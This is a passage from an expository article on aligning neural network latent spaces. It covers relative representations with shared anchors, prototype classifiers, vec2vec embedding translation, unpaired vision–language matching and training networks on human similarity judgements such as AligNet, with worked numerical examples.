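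The later layers must learn to use these descriptions instead of codes. On MNIST, ordinary autoencoders had a reconstruction error of 0.66, which rose to 97.79 when Moschella and colleagues exchanged their decoders. With relative representations, the error was slightly higher before the exchange, at 1.18, but rose only to 2.83 after it. Performance fell more with larger and more varied networks. On ImageNet, four encoders scored between 73 and 82 out of 100 with their own classifiers, but only between 31 and 62 with each other's.

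A prototype case network already works in a similar way, because it classifies an input only by its distances to a list of prototypes, and these distances don't change when the latent space is rotated. But each network learns its own prototypes. The third distance may be to a 6 in one network and to a 0 in another, so the second network could misclassify an input if it used the first one's distances. Anchors avoid this problem because both networks encode the same anchor inputs.

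Two prototype case networks could share prototypes in the same way. The designers would choose 15 images, and each network would use its own codes for those images as its prototypes, in the same order. In the square example, with one image per class, both networks would represent an image of class 1 by the squared distances 0, 2, 4 and 2. Each could then classify correctly from the other's distances, even though it misclassifies all of the other's codes.

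Shared prototypes would remove differences in orientation, position and order, but not differences in which things are close together. System E, described earlier, has the same layout as A but with classes 2 and 3 swapped, so it would describe class 1 by the distances 0, 4, 2 and 2. The smallest distance still identifies the class, but the class least similar to class 1 is class 2 in E and class 3 in A. With learned weights as uneven as the digit network's, such differences could also change the predicted class. Sharing prototypes between machines also wouldn't make either machine's latent space more like a person's.

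The choice of anchors matters too. Moschella and colleagues often picked them at random, but Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) learn them in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. They describe the learned anchors as "semantic prototypes". Each anchor is a weighted average of the codes of many shared inputs, with the same weights in every network. One loss term spreads the anchors over the data, much as $R_2$ does with prototypes, and another keeps them from pointing in the same direction. The method has no decoder, so nobody can see what an anchor looks like.

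They also replace the cosine with

$$s(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{a}) = (\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average code and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the codes vary in each direction. This corrects for stretching as well as rotation. If one network's only coordinate is twice as large as another's, both differences double but the variance quadruples, so the similarity stays the same.

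With 300 anchors on the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, the RexNet encoder scored 81.6 with its own classifier. With a classifier trained on another type of network, it scored 53.1 using random anchors and cosines, and 78.3 using the new method. The new method needs many more shared inputs than ASP used, and its performance levelled off only at 5,000 to 10,000 images. Svendsen and colleagues warn that it may fail if one latent space is a strongly curved version of the other.

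### Matching large models without pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to do without pairs, but for large models. It presents vec2vec, which translates between the codes of different text models. Instead of pairs, vec2vec uses critics like ASP's and loss terms that restrict the translation. One term penalizes differences between a code and the result of translating it into the other latent space and back. Another penalizes changes in the similarities between texts.

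Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on each model's codes for a million text passages, using different passages for each model. They then translated the codes of new passages and found the nearest of 8,192 codes from the other model. The nearest code belonged to the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the figure ranged from 1% to 100%. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

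Pictures and text are harder to match. The method in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, by Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), first divides each model's codes into 30 clusters and searches for the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. It then uses this rough match to estimate which picture goes with which caption, fits a rotation to those estimates, and repeats both steps.

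Across 21 combinations of vision and language models, an average of 15.4% of captions lay closer to a picture than its own caption did. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, reaches 0.06%. Matching identified the right one of ten class names for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but among 1,000 captions, about 154 would typically rank above the correct one. Adding up to 100 matched pairs improved the results substantially.

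### Training on people's judgements

*Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) compares networks with people's similarity judgements on six sets of pictures: animals, cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. To bring ordinary networks closer to people, Muttenthaler and colleagues used odd-one-out choices from a larger collection called THINGS.

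A linear transformation like the one they fitted can weaken useful distinctions that people's judgments didn't test. Suppose a network's first coordinate separates dogs from tools but also varies a little with the lighting, and its second coordinate separates breeds. Three photographs show a spaniel at (0.3, 0), another spaniel at (0, 0) and a terrier at (0.3, 1). The first spaniel's squared distance is 0.09 to the other spaniel and 1 to the terrier. If people have only judged dogs against tools, shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth may be consistent with all their choices. But it reduces the squared distance to the terrier to 0.01, so the network would now show the terrier as the most similar case.

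AligNet is a more ambitious method for matching networks to people. It appeared in a preprint, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), and then in *Nature* in November 2025. The researchers fit a teacher network to the THINGS choices. They then use the teacher to estimate similarities among many more images, and train other networks, the students, to reproduce its estimates. This process, called distillation, lets a limited number of human choices influence a large amount of training.

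The researchers tested the students on new human choices at three levels, from coarse distinctions to fine ones. All the networks improved, most on coarse distinctions. Their improvement on fine ones surprised the researchers, because the THINGS choices mostly reflect coarse categories and neither teacher nor students had learned from human judgements of fine differences. The students also generalised better on other tasks.

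### Whose representation?

In one of the tests, AligNet's students agreed with the human answers more often than people agreed with each other (89.21%). The human answer for each set of images was the one that most participants had chosen, so the students could get this result without understanding people better than people do. If 80% of people choose one image and 20% another, two random people agree 68% of the time. A network that always gives the popular answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time and with the majority every time.

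A network trained in this way matches an average, which may not be any one person's representation. If 60% of people compare birds by colour and 40% by shape, the majority answer will always follow colour. The network's answers will then differ from those of the other 40% whenever colour and shape conflict, and its high score will not show this. A network meant to match one person would have to learn from that person's own choices, which would provide far less data.

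Some differences between people may resemble the rotations between networks. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), reports that brain scans of different people responding to the same stimuli have geometric structures that can be aligned. But two people whose brain activity has a similar structure may still disagree about which item is the odd one out.

The best representation also depends on what a person has to do with it. In the surveys by Tucker and colleagues, some people matched hand movements to holes. They did better with sketches of the movement when they chose the codes, but with points on a map when they read them. The researchers suggest that a sketch is easier to make from a movement, while a point is easier to turn into an answer. These layouts reflected the researchers' own ideas of what people would find natural, so a network that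 matched one perfectly might still not match the people who used it.

### Human judgements and prototype classifiers

Nobody seems to have trained a prototype case network on human similarity judgements. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) may be the closest work. It describes a classifier that shows people similar past cases to help them decide. The network learns from class labels and from people's judgements of which of two images is more like a third, and it predicted both well. In direct comparisons, people found the cases it selected more similar to the new case, and they made better decisions with them. But these cases were real examples rather than learned prototypes.

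The same idea would be easy to add to the loss of a prototype case network. If a person says that $\mathbf{x}$ is more like $\mathbf{x}^+$ than $\mathbf{x}^-$, a typical extra term is

$$\max\big(0,\ \|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}^+)\|^2 - \|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}^-)\|^2 + \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a small margin. People could also compare an image with two decoded prototypes, in which case the prototypes themselves would replace $f(\mathbf{x}^+)$ and $f(\mathbf{x}^-)$. The 6 from the opening example lies at a squared distance of 0.70 from the 0 prototype and 0.88 from the 5. If a person thought that it looked more like the 5, then with a margin of 0.1 the term would add 0.88 − 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.28 to the loss, and training would try to bring the 6 closer to the 5 than to the 0.
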